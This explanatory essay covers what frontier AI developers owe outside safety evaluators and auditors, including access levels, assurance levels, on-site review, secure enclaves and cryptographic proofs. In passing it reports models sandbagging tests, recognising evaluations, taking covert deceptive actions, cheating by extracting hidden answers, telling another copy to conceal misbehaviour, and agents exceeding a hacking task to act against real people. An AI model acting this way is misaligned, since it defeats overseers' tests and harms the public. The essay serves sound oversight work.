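# What AI developers owe outside safety researchers: access, information and the right to publish

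## Who are the outside researchers, and why might developers owe them information?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. They sell the use of these models over the internet but keep the models on their own computers. They also run most of the safety tests, choose which results to publish and write the documents that everyone else uses to learn about the models. Outside researchers, people who study a developer's models or safety practices without working for it, try to check what the developer reports. They can question a model as any customer can, but they need the developer's consent to get most other evidence.

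That consent matters more now than it did when outside testing was a courtesy before a product launch. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models and proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies to verify the slowdown. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, pointed out that nobody has yet set a standard for rigorous audits.

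### Four groups of outsiders

Evaluators test a model, or assess its risks, under an agreement with the developer. Only a few private organisations specialise in this, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it signed a non-disclosure agreement and in return got the finished model, a "railfree" version (apparently without the usual safeguards), the model's unedited reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. Embedded evaluators do similar work inside the company, with access to some of its internal systems and employees.

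Auditors check a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, using information the public cannot see. An evaluator might test how well a model can hack, while an auditor would check whether the company's published statement about hacking is true and whether the company follows its own rules when a test goes badly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for such audits, but says that auditing as it defines the term does not yet exist. The closest example it cites is METR's review of a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models.

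Government institutes test models on behalf of a state. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has built up a large testing team since November 2023, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* notes that it has an advantage over private testers because it can draw on national security information. Its American counterpart, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press, which wrote the story, that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. So a developer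 can tell a government a great deal without the public learning any of it.

The remaining researchers have no agreement with the developer. They include academics, journalists and independent security specialists, and they work through ordinary accounts, which the company can restrict, as Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research* describes. They may also face legal claims for breaking the terms of service. Brundage and colleagues report that providers under heavy load sometimes substitute a weaker version of a model without notice, so these researchers cannot always be sure which one they have tested. Moving from this group into the others has depended on connections. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) found that evaluators without an existing relationship with a company got limited access. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that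 some evaluators were also attacked for their close connections to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long interest in catastrophic risks from AI.

### What stays inside the company

The most important thing a developer holds is the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model. A developer also keeps checkpoints, saved versions from different points in training, which would let a researcher see when an ability or unwanted behavior first appeared. It knows what the training data contained, and so whether the data included the questions in a test. It writes the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's words. Often it also has a helpful-only model, a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests.

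Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The developer can read this raw chain of thought, while users commonly see a summary or nothing. The developer also has the results of its own tests, including those it left out of its public reports, and records of what went wrong when its employees used the model in their daily work. Brundage and colleagues also list system logs, records of computing use, board minutes and interviews with staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none, and that auditors mostly need access to people.

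Outside researchers can do plenty of useful work without the developer's help. Anyone with an account can find out whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, likewise said in *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) that some evaluations require the developer's help and others don't.

Evaluators also need to keep some material confidential. A test loses its value once its questions enter a model's training data, since a high score may then show only that the model remembers the answers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, therefore treat confidentiality as something each side needs from the other. But according to Brundage and colleagues, companies often decline to guarantee that they will not train on an evaluator's material.

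### One failed test, four explanations

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to break into a practice computer network, and it fails in all fifty attempts. The developer would like to report that the model lacks the skill, which may be true, but there are three other possible explanations. Refusal training may be making the model hold back, in which case the protection lasts only until someone finds a wording that gets round it, or steals the weights and trains the refusals away. The system prompt in this product may forbid hacking, in which case another product that uses the same model without that instruction would behave differently. Or the model may have recognised the test and failed on purpose, which would cast doubt on every other reassuring result it has produced. A flat refusal is easy to spot, but a half-hearted attempt that ends in a report of no weaknesses found could have any of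 the four causes.

To find out whether refusal training is the cause, the evaluator needs the helpful-only model. If that version gets into the network, the model had the skill all along. Two versions of one model can behave very differently. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that, across 24 test environments, the standard version of GPT-5 took covert, deceptive actions 2.46% of the time and the helpful-only version 28.36%. Those tests measured deception, not hacking, so they aren't direct evidence of hidden skill, but they do show that a result on one version may reveal little about another.

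The system prompt is a simpler matter. The evaluator reads it, asks for a version without the instruction and runs the test again.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect, but the raw chain of thought helps because a model that plans to fail may write the plan down. In METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about whether anything made the results misleading, also gave METR confidence. Researchers need such answers as well as the reasoning. If the developer has penalised the model for writing down bad intentions, their absence from the reasoning is weak evidence, and only the developer knows whether it has done so.

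Even so, the method may be becoming less effective. Apollo Research (2026) warned that a deceptive model with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, could look harmless in testing and behave differently after release. It asked for deeper access, including to the model's internals. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the non-profit lab Transluce, told Krywko that older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised who was talking to them, but that this is no longer visible in newer models. Evaluators can also compare the finished model with checkpoints, which are earlier versions of it. If an earlier version got into the network and the finished one cannot, the evaluator has good reason to ask what changed.

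The remaining explanation is that the model was unable to do the task, which no single document can prove. An evaluator can conclude this only after ruling out the other explanations, and only if the test gave the model a fair chance. OpenAI itself says that a claim about capability is only as strong as the elicitation behind it, which means drawing out a model's best performance with good prompts and software tools. The developer's own test results are useful here. If its engineers got the model into a similar network with better tools, the fifty failures reflect the evaluator's set-up more than the model's ability.

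Generous disclosure does not guarantee a clear answer. With everything it received on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is roughly how many hours a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave an estimate of about 11 hours, leaving them out gave 71, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considered none of these figures robust. It learned more from the incidents OpenAI had shared, which included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, something a test designed outside the company might never have provoked.

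### Three senses of "owe"

A developer may owe information because a law requires it, because the company has promised it, or because withholding it would be wrong. Much of the disagreement over access comes from confusing these reasons. When a company says it has gone well beyond its obligations, it usually means its legal ones, while its critics are usually talking about ethical ones, so both may be right.

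Legal duties can be vague even when they address outside access directly. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the code does not specify what "appropriate" means in practice.

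Developers' promises to outside researchers range from signed contracts to social media posts. In a September 2026 post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. The programme OpenAI announced in November was narrower, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Staff from four organisations would see some internal models and training processes. One of the four, Apollo Research, said that if contacted by an employee OpenAI had not approved in advance, it would have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects the relationships to deepen. An evaluator could hardly sue over Altman's post, but it was still a promise, and people outside the company had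 reason to rely on it.

The ethical sense of "owe" applies even where no law or promise does. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how the three senses can differ within a single project. The agreement gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. Both sides informally understood that OpenAI would review the text only for confidential material, and METR says its conclusions did not change. Neither the agreement nor the understanding settles the ethical question of whether a developer should have such a right.

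### The argument for an ethical duty

A developer collects the revenue from a model, but if the model helps someone mount a cyberattack or does unintended damage, much of the harm falls on people who never bought it and had no say in its release. A company that exposes others to danger owes them some grounds for believing its assurances of safety. Few members of the public could make sense of a training log, so experts have to read it for them. On this view, developers owe the information to the public, and researchers receive it on the public's behalf. A researcher's claim to it therefore depends on competence, discretion and independence, and a developer may owe a qualified auditor things that it does not owe to everyone who asks.

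Brundage and colleagues give two reasons why a company should not be the only one to supply these grounds. Close-knit teams dismiss their own doubts, so even a conscientious company will miss dangers that an outsider would see. And a company that gains from an early release is badly placed to judge whether the release is safe. As evidence that outsiders help, Brundage and colleagues cite tests in which the British and American institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* records a keynote in which Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, made the point about incentives: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

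Other industries have mostly stopped letting companies be the only judges of their own products' safety, often after a disaster. The United States began requiring approval before drugs could be sold only after a sulfanilamide medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. The thalidomide tragedy of 1957 to 1961 led it to require companies to show that their drugs work, too. In aviation, self-certification gradually returned. The American regulator delegated so much that Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Among the Boeing employees whose job was to represent the regulator's interests, 39% perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

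Financial audit is the closest parallel. An outside accountant reads a company's confidential records and publishes an opinion on its accounts, so the public gets an independent check while the records stay private. Brundage and colleagues would have AI auditors treat a system card, the developer's public report on a model's tests and risks, much as accountants treat a financial statement. They acknowledge that audits can fail. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, and an auditor that stands to lose that much money is unlikely to judge its client impartially. Several of the paper's authors also have a interest in the proposal, because they work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could expect work from an auditing regime.

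AI auditing lacks the agreed standards that financial auditing has. An accountant checks the books against accounting rules that existed before the audit began, but AI assessors disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability, and the criteria for passing are often unstated. An auditor can still check whether a company did what it said it would do, but a company that said very little will pass easily. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to fall back on applicable law and informal best practice. This is sensible, but it implies that nothing firmer exists. Under Europe's CE marking scheme, many manufacturers declare their own products safe. This works because they test against agreed standards, keep technical files and accept legal responsibility, while an accredited outside body reviews high-risk products. Self-certification can therefore work with agreed standards, but even outside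 auditors will struggle without them. Lawmakers in California and dozens of countries nonetheless want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

Developers also change their models often, so a finding can go out of date within weeks. Outside assessors rarely get more than a few weeks to assess a model, compared with months for an aircraft. And unlike a ledger, a model can give different answers depending on who appears to be using it. Transluce reported in August 2026 that models gave somewhat more cautious answers when the user appeared to be on the staff of an AI lab, though the effects were small on average.

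The parallel with finance also supports less access than some researchers would like. Financial audits open confidential records only to a few accountable professionals, so they are no precedent for giving a doctoral student a right to a model's weights. Researchers who have no agreement with a developer have a better precedent in computer security, where companies invite strangers to look for flaws and pay them for what they find. These researchers mainly need developers to offer a safe harbour, an assurance that good-faith research will not lead to an account ban or a lawsuit.

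### The main objections

The commercial objection to access is that a method that took years to develop loses much of its value once a competitor learns it, and that even with a confidentiality agreement, a developer can punish a leak but not undo it. NTIA's *AI system access for researchers and other third parties* lists exposure of trade secrets among the principal risks of access. But companies already share secrets with financial auditors, prospective buyers and security testers under tight controls.

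A security failure can harm the public as well as the developer's profits. Every extra person or machine with access to the weights gives a thief another way to steal a dangerous capability, and a complete description of a model's safeguards would also show people how to defeat them. These risks weigh much more against publication than against inspection on the developer's own premises.

A separate worry is that disclosure could speed up rivals even if nobody steals anything. Outsiders checking how a company trained a model need largely the same knowledge as competitors training their own, and if disclosure speeds up the race, everyone has less time to make the technology safe. A training method could help a rival a good deal, but an incident report would help much less.

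Answering auditors' questions also takes staff time, and the employees best able to do it are often the ones who would otherwise be making the model safer. If Chiodo is right that auditors need people more than documents, it will take a lot of their time. Brundage and colleagues accept that some of this burden will never go away, and that careful companies that take it on may lose ground to careless ones. That possible disadvantage is a reason to ask the same of every developer.

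Evaluators themselves worry that a favourable report from an outsider may persuade the public that a model is safe when nobody can show that it is. UK AISI considers the science too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay from inside the campaign group ControlAI, goes much further, arguing that companies whose work might kill everyone should have to prove that it will not, whereas evaluations let them carry on until someone else demonstrates a danger. The essay adds that evaluators depend on those companies for access and so end up helping with their public relations. The writer knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked or delayed. Readers replied that lawmakers find it easier to require testing when competent testers already exist.

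The complaint about dependence supports a duty to disclose, since an evaluator with a right to access could not lose it by publishing unfavorable findings. The complaint about the burden of proof is harder to answer, because an evaluator could see everything a developer has, report a serious danger and still have no power to stop the release.

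## What can a developer disclose, and how can it do so securely?

A developer that agrees to outside testing must still decide how much access to the model to give, which records to share, how long the evaluator gets, and whether anything may leave the developer's own computers. The two sides had no common vocabulary for negotiating these terms until January 2026, when Charnock and colleagues proposed one for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. They treat access to the model, information about it and time as separate things, because a developer can provide a lot of one and little of another.

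### Access, information and time

Black-box access lets an evaluator send the model text and read what comes back. Charnock and colleagues include access to checkpoints, helpful-only models and the raw chain of thought, and the option to switch off classifiers, the separate filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. In each case the evaluator still sees only output. An evaluator can therefore learn a lot about why a model failed a hacking test without examining its internals.

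Grey-box access exposes some of a model's internals. A language model writes by scoring every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing among them. Grey-box access can show the evaluator those scores, often as log-probabilities (the logarithms of each token's probability). Suppose a model writes working malware once in a thousand attempts. An evaluator who asks a hundred times has less than a one-in-ten chance of seeing it. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can add up the figures for the tokens in a known dangerous answer to calculate how likely the model is to write it, though only in that exact wording. Grey-box access also includes fine-tuning, or training the model further on the evaluator's own examples. If a little extra training brings out a dangerous ability, the model probably had most of it already.

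White-box access gives an evaluator full access to the model. The evaluator can read and change the activations (the numbers a model computes while producing an answer) and can see the gradients, which show how the result would shift if an internal number changed slightly. A researcher could, for example, look for a pattern of activations that accompanies lying, suppress it and observe what the model does.

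Charnock and colleagues divide information into four kinds and grade each as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. Material is "dual-use" if it could help with harmful as well as legitimate work.

| | Black-box access or minimal information | Grey-box access or substantial information | White-box access or comprehensive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Outputs, raw chain of thought, checkpoints, helpful-only version | Log-probabilities, fine-tuning, some activations | All activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal, the safety filters themselves |
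| Training data | Excluded sources, dual-use topics included | Share of dual-use material, estimate of what got past the filters | Full breakdown, selection methods, controlled searches of the data |
| Deployment settings | System prompt, tools and permissions | Sampling settings, non-public tool configurations | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Internal evaluations | Statements about results, such as yes-or-no attestations | Methods, sample sizes, margins of error | Full reports and transcripts |
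| Safety measures | List of safeguards, types of incident tracked | Design and accuracy of filters, thresholds for blocking | Refusal-training data, rules on staff access |

The evaluator mostly has to trust the developer about the disclosures in the left-hand column. For example, an attestation that internal results do not contradict the evaluator's is useful, but the evaluator cannot check it. A full transcript would show whether a low score came from a weak model or a careless test. But it might also contain details about a pathogen or a way to bypass the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest redacting anything the result does not depend on and giving the riskiest reports only to evaluators with strong security.

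Developers naturally prefer the left-hand column. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which sets out the practices of the industry body's member companies, recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and weights. But it also explains that repeating a developer's test may take a near-identical model and complete documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules, so the minimum necessary for that work can be extensive.

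Evaluators also need time. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually run the tools they already have and find the obvious problems, because they lack the time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer evaluation ties up the developer's staff and may delay the release. If the developer keeps changing the model during the evaluation, the results may apply to a version that nobody will use.

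A developer that restricts evaluators in one way can partly make up for it in another. Log-probabilities give a steadier estimate from fewer attempts, and good documentation saves the evaluator from rediscovering what the developer knows, so both save time. Documentation doesn't save time if a thousand pages of it arrive two days before the deadline. For some problems, no such substitute works. For example, a model may have a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour when a particular phrase appears. An evaluator who can only send text has to guess the phrase, and even the full training dataset may not help much.

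### Access levels and the EU code

Charnock and colleagues group these items into three access levels. Access Level 1 (AL1) combines black-box access with minimal information and suits minor updates or models that pose little risk. AL2 adds grey-box tools, such as log-probabilities and fine-tuning without filters, and a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests. It suits models that are much more capable than their predecessors. AL3 provides white-box access and comprehensive information. It suits cases where the decision to release depends on the result or where privacy technology makes such access safe. AL1 and AL2 call for at least 20 business days, and AL3 for more. Outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, which is less time than even AL1 calls for.

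The bundles don't fully match their labels. AL1 includes the design and accuracy of the safety filters, which counts as substantial information in the taxonomy. AL2 includes no more about training data than AL1 does, because Charnock and colleagues found no leading company that had disclosed more.

Under the EU code, "appropriate" access can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, which they match to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. They support AL1 by pointing to common practice. They also argue that, because the code calls for the least restricted versions of a model, with their chains of thought, for monitoring after release, it would be odd to withhold them from evaluators before release. For AL2 they cite cases in which a developer has offered log-probabilities, fine-tuning or control over sampling. They place AL3 beyond the state of the art because, as of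 January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps to itself.

This interpretation is reasonable, but Charnock and colleagues relied on public information, and they acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation and that following best practice may not be enough to comply with it. They also assembled AL2 from different engagements, so it's possible that no single evaluator has ever had all of it. Developers also have some influence over a standard that follows industry practice, because they would lower it if they all offered less.

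The same label can also mean different things in different papers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, adopted the same three levels but put the raw chain of thought and the system prompt in AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues put both in AL1. An evaluator whose contract promises "AL1" should ask which definition applies.

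### Why assurance levels are a different scale

Brundage and colleagues published a similarly named scale the same month. Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | Length | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, company statements, a few interviews | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
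| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, incident and decision records, interviews across the company | Long-running concealment, secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
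| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The access levels describe what an evaluator receives when testing a model, while the assurance levels describe what an auditor can conclude about a company. Those conclusions also depend on how long the auditor stays, whom the auditor can question and how far the auditor has to trust the answers. An evaluator given AL3 access to one model may learn more about it than any outsider has learned about a closed model, and still not know that the company is using a more dangerous one internally. Brundage and colleagues call this portfolio blindness. To rule it out, an auditor at AAL-3 would account for the company's computing power, since a large secret training run would leave some of it unexplained.

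The two scales also differ in how well they guard against dishonest developers. An AL1 evaluator relies partly on the developer's assertions and has no particular means of testing them. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 to catch mistakes and carelessness but probably not fraud. AAL-3 should expose most concealment. AAL-4, intended for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, should satisfy even someone who assumes that the company will cheat whenever it can.

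They described AAL-1 as achievable when they wrote and expected AAL-2 to become so by the middle of 2026. They suggested early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, with much uncertainty and only if serious investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of advanced models and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading ones.

### Using a model without holding a copy

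Developers worry less about what an evaluator learns than about that information, or the model itself, spreading further. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) provides the main answer by observing that a model is both information and a tool. Its weights are a file that anyone can copy, but they also do useful work when run on a computer. A developer can therefore let evaluators use the model without giving them the file.

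Before that, the debate about responsible publication had mostly been about which information to hold back. Shevlane used DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft, to show why this works badly. Microsoft's researchers worried about offensive output, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate any text unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, and then they could use the model without limits. No version of the file could have allowed only good uses. Developers also cannot take information back or stop its recipients from passing it on.

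Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls limit who may use the model and for what. Modification controls stop people from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls. Both are much easier to maintain if the model stays on the developer's servers, as OpenAI's GPT-3 did. Shevlane wrote mainly about ordinary users, but he also suggested that developers let academics run interpretability tests, which examine a model's inner workings, on a private model without giving them a copy.

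In 2023, Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager considered model access from the researchers' perspective. According to Hurel and colleagues, Bucknall and Trager distinguished sampling a model's output, inspecting its internals, fine-tuning it and modifying it, and found "little clarity" about which functions researchers would find most useful. The taxonomy that Charnock and colleagues published in 2026 builds on this work. Hurel and colleagues then asked what could go wrong with each kind of access.

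Their taskforce drew on 39 experts, including staff from AI companies, and held three workshops in late 2025 with Google's support. It considered only closed models, and looked at the theft of a model, the reconstruction of its methods, tampering, ways round its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after the work ends. The experts rated the risks high, medium or low for each kind of access. Permission to change a model's internals carried the most risk overall, with high ratings for tampering, getting round safeguards and direct harmful use. Permission to read the internals was rated high for theft. Detailed knowledge of training data was rated high for reconstruction, because the methods behind a dataset are close to a recipe. Ordinary questioning was among the safest kinds of access, but was still rated medium for theft.

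The authors call these ratings indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical, but they also describe real cases. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have copied its models by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to many questions. American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing plans for the company's AI computing centres. Only one of the incidents in the report began with material that a developer had given to outside researchers. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Structured access avoids giving researchers copies of the model, as Meta had done.

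That record supports controlled access, but it cannot show that deep access is safe, because outsiders have had so little deep access that they could not have leaked much.

### Research interfaces

Most commonly, the evaluator connects to the developer's servers and sends a request. The servers run the model and return its answer, along with any extra data the developer has agreed to include. For fine-tuning, the evaluator uploads examples, the developer trains a separate copy of the model on them, and the evaluator gets permission to query that copy. In principle, white-box research could work the same way. The evaluator would send an instruction such as "record these activations while the model answers this question", and the servers would return the measurements. The developer keeps the weights, a log of every request and the power to close the account.

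Black-box access exposes the developer to distillation, but any paying customer can attempt that, so refusing this access to evaluators protects little. Sharing the raw chain of thought adds risk, because a rival could learn more from it than from what customers see. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help with a cyberattack.

Grey-box access leaks information about the model in a subtler way. A model might score 100,000 possible tokens at each step, but it uses a fixed linear formula to calculate those scores from a much shorter internal list of perhaps 5,000 numbers. The sets of scores an attacker collects can therefore vary in only 5,000 independent ways, no matter how many sets there are. By counting those ways, the attacker learns the length of the list, and so something about the model's size and design. The developer can make this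 harder by returning only the top few scores, but that also gives the evaluator less information. White-box access carries a greater risk, since someone with enough activations and gradients might be able to reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights.

Most of the protections are standard in computer security. Hurel and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, physical security keys, session logs, interfaces that offer only the functions a particular test requires, and contracts that forbid training other models on the output. These measures should deter an organisation whose future work depends on its reputation from misusing its access. They are weaker against a government that has broken into the evaluator's network. Charnock and colleagues nonetheless think AL2 is within reach today, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing safeguards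 can probably handle any that remain. That seems right for log-probabilities and supervised fine-tuning, which developers have offered before.

The protections do less for the evaluator, whose confidential questions still end up on the developer's computers.

Evaluators also have to maintain their own security. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents with internet access had gone well outside their task during a hacking test and taken sustained action against real people. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. The institute was ready to resume most of its work by October. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to show that they can handle privileged access before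 they receive it, and the incident makes that requirement hard to dismiss as a mere excuse for secrecy.

Outside evaluators routinely use black-box interfaces and occasionally use grey-box ones. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving the two government institutes ongoing access to its systems during development. At the start of 2026, white-box research on closed models through an interface was still a proposal.

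### Working on the developer's premises

Some material is too sensitive to send and too varied to put behind an interface, but the developer can still give a researcher monitored access to it. The researcher signs a confidentiality agreement, passes a background check and works in a supervised room or on a company laptop that records its use. The researcher can then read full test reports, search incident records, run tests on internal systems and ask an engineer what an ambiguous entry means. The developer keeps every file and can check the researcher's notes for secrets before releasing them.

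Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI audits use "clean teams" and "clean rooms", as company acquisitions do. When one company considers buying another, it may send a clean team to read the target's confidential records in a clean room. The team's members take no part in business decisions that the secrets could influence. A developer could also split the work so that nobody outside the company sees both the training methods and the security plans.

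A supervised room stops people from copying files, but they still remember what they read. An evaluator who visits several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. Technology can't prevent this, so developers have to rely on contracts and waiting periods before a change of employer. Supervision also creates a problem for the evaluator, because a developer that can watch a test can learn how to pass the next one. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that keep the developer from observing or influencing the work.

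On-site work is also slow and expensive. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine scrutiny will need simpler bureaucratic procedures and technology that scales. On-site access is still the only practical way to combine documents, systems and conversation. AI companies have begun to offer it to a few chosen organisations, and its most ambitious form is embedding evaluators within the company.

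### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a sealed area inside a computer's processors. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it, and issues a signed certificate identifying the software running inside. A developer and an evaluator can therefore put a secret model and a secret test into the same machine without showing them to each other.

*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes the procedure using PySyft, a free software tool from the non-profit OpenMined. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs them, while the evaluator prepares its questions and scoring code. One of them launches and pays for an enclave, perhaps at a cloud company, but gains only the power to switch the machine off. Each side checks the enclave's certificate to confirm that the enclave contains the agreed software. Next, both upload their material, redacting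 parts of the code if necessary, and review and approve the code. The test then runs, and the people named in the agreement receive the results.

In 2024 OpenMined, Anthropic and UK AISI first tried the method without any secrets, using GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that it took just over 28 minutes to devise and approve the test, with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds of that, and people spent most of the rest reaching agreement.

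In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial with real secrets, in which two evaluators, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the American non-profit AVERI, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions or the model's responses. That is a real advance on an ordinary interface, where the developer could read everything, though "frontier-class" is generous for a small, inexpensive model. The trial showed that an enclave can protect both sides in a black-box test, but it did not let the evaluators examine the model's internals.

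Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from the enclave hardware below 5%, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports a negligible slowdown on newer Nvidia chips. Leaks are a harder problem. The 2024 trial revealed the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts) to the outside researcher. The largest models run on many chips at once, and the timing of messages between those chips could reveal details of the design even if nobody can read the messages. Attackers have also found flaws in earlier enclaves, so both sides have to trust the chip maker and the service that verifies its certificates.

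A developer can also veto code it dislikes. This veto is tolerable for a fixed list of questions but would be a nuisance for a researcher who finds something odd and wants to change the test immediately.

Enclaves could also help verify that the model customers are using is the one that passed a test. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that an enclave run the test and publish a signed result in a public register. A customer could later check that the model answering their questions is the one in the register. This would stop a company from testing a cautious version and selling a different one, but it would not prove that the test was good.

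The same software can let outside researchers query private records. The researcher writes a program using made-up data in the same format as the real data. Once the owner approves the program, it runs on the real data and returns only the answer. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, worked with OpenMined to let outsiders study a private training dataset this way. NIST, the American standards agency, has announced a collaboration with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners. Enclaves work, but they have been tried only a few times, and evaluators do not yet use them routinely on the most capable models.

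### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a statement is true without revealing why. For an AI model, the developer first makes a commitment by running the weights through a mathematical function that produces a short string of characters, then publishing the string. Nobody can recover the weights from the string, but if the developer swaps in different weights, the string will no longer match.

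*zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives a precise version. The public knows the model's declared architecture *A*, the test sequences *S*, the quantity the test measures, the commitment *C* and a claimed result *v*. Only the developer knows the weights, θ. The developer then proves that it knows weights θ that match *C*, and that a model with architecture *A* and these weights gets the result *v* on *S*. An honest auditor will accept the proof if this statement is true, and the developer has practically no chance of producing a proof that passes if it is false. The auditor learns nothing else about the weights and can check the proof without owning the computers needed to run the model.

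*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) extends the idea to training. The developer commits to a dataset and proves, step by step, that training on it produced the committed weights. An auditor can then request a calculation on the data and weights, such as a check for whether a recommendation system suppresses certain posts, and receive the result with a proof that it is correct. The data and weights stay secret, but the method reveals the model's architecture, which is also a valuable secret for some developers.

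These proofs could answer the trade-secret objection better than any other method, because nobody has to trust the auditor with anything. They would also help to catch a dishonest developer, which is why Brundage and colleagues include "proof of training" among the tools for AAL-3. However, a proof has to cover every arithmetical operation, and training a large model takes a vast number of them. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) concluded that even the most efficient general-purpose systems cannot handle a training run without significant optimisation. Some systems check only a random sample of the training steps, which makes the result probable rather than certain. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still describes training proofs as prototypes with long-term goals.

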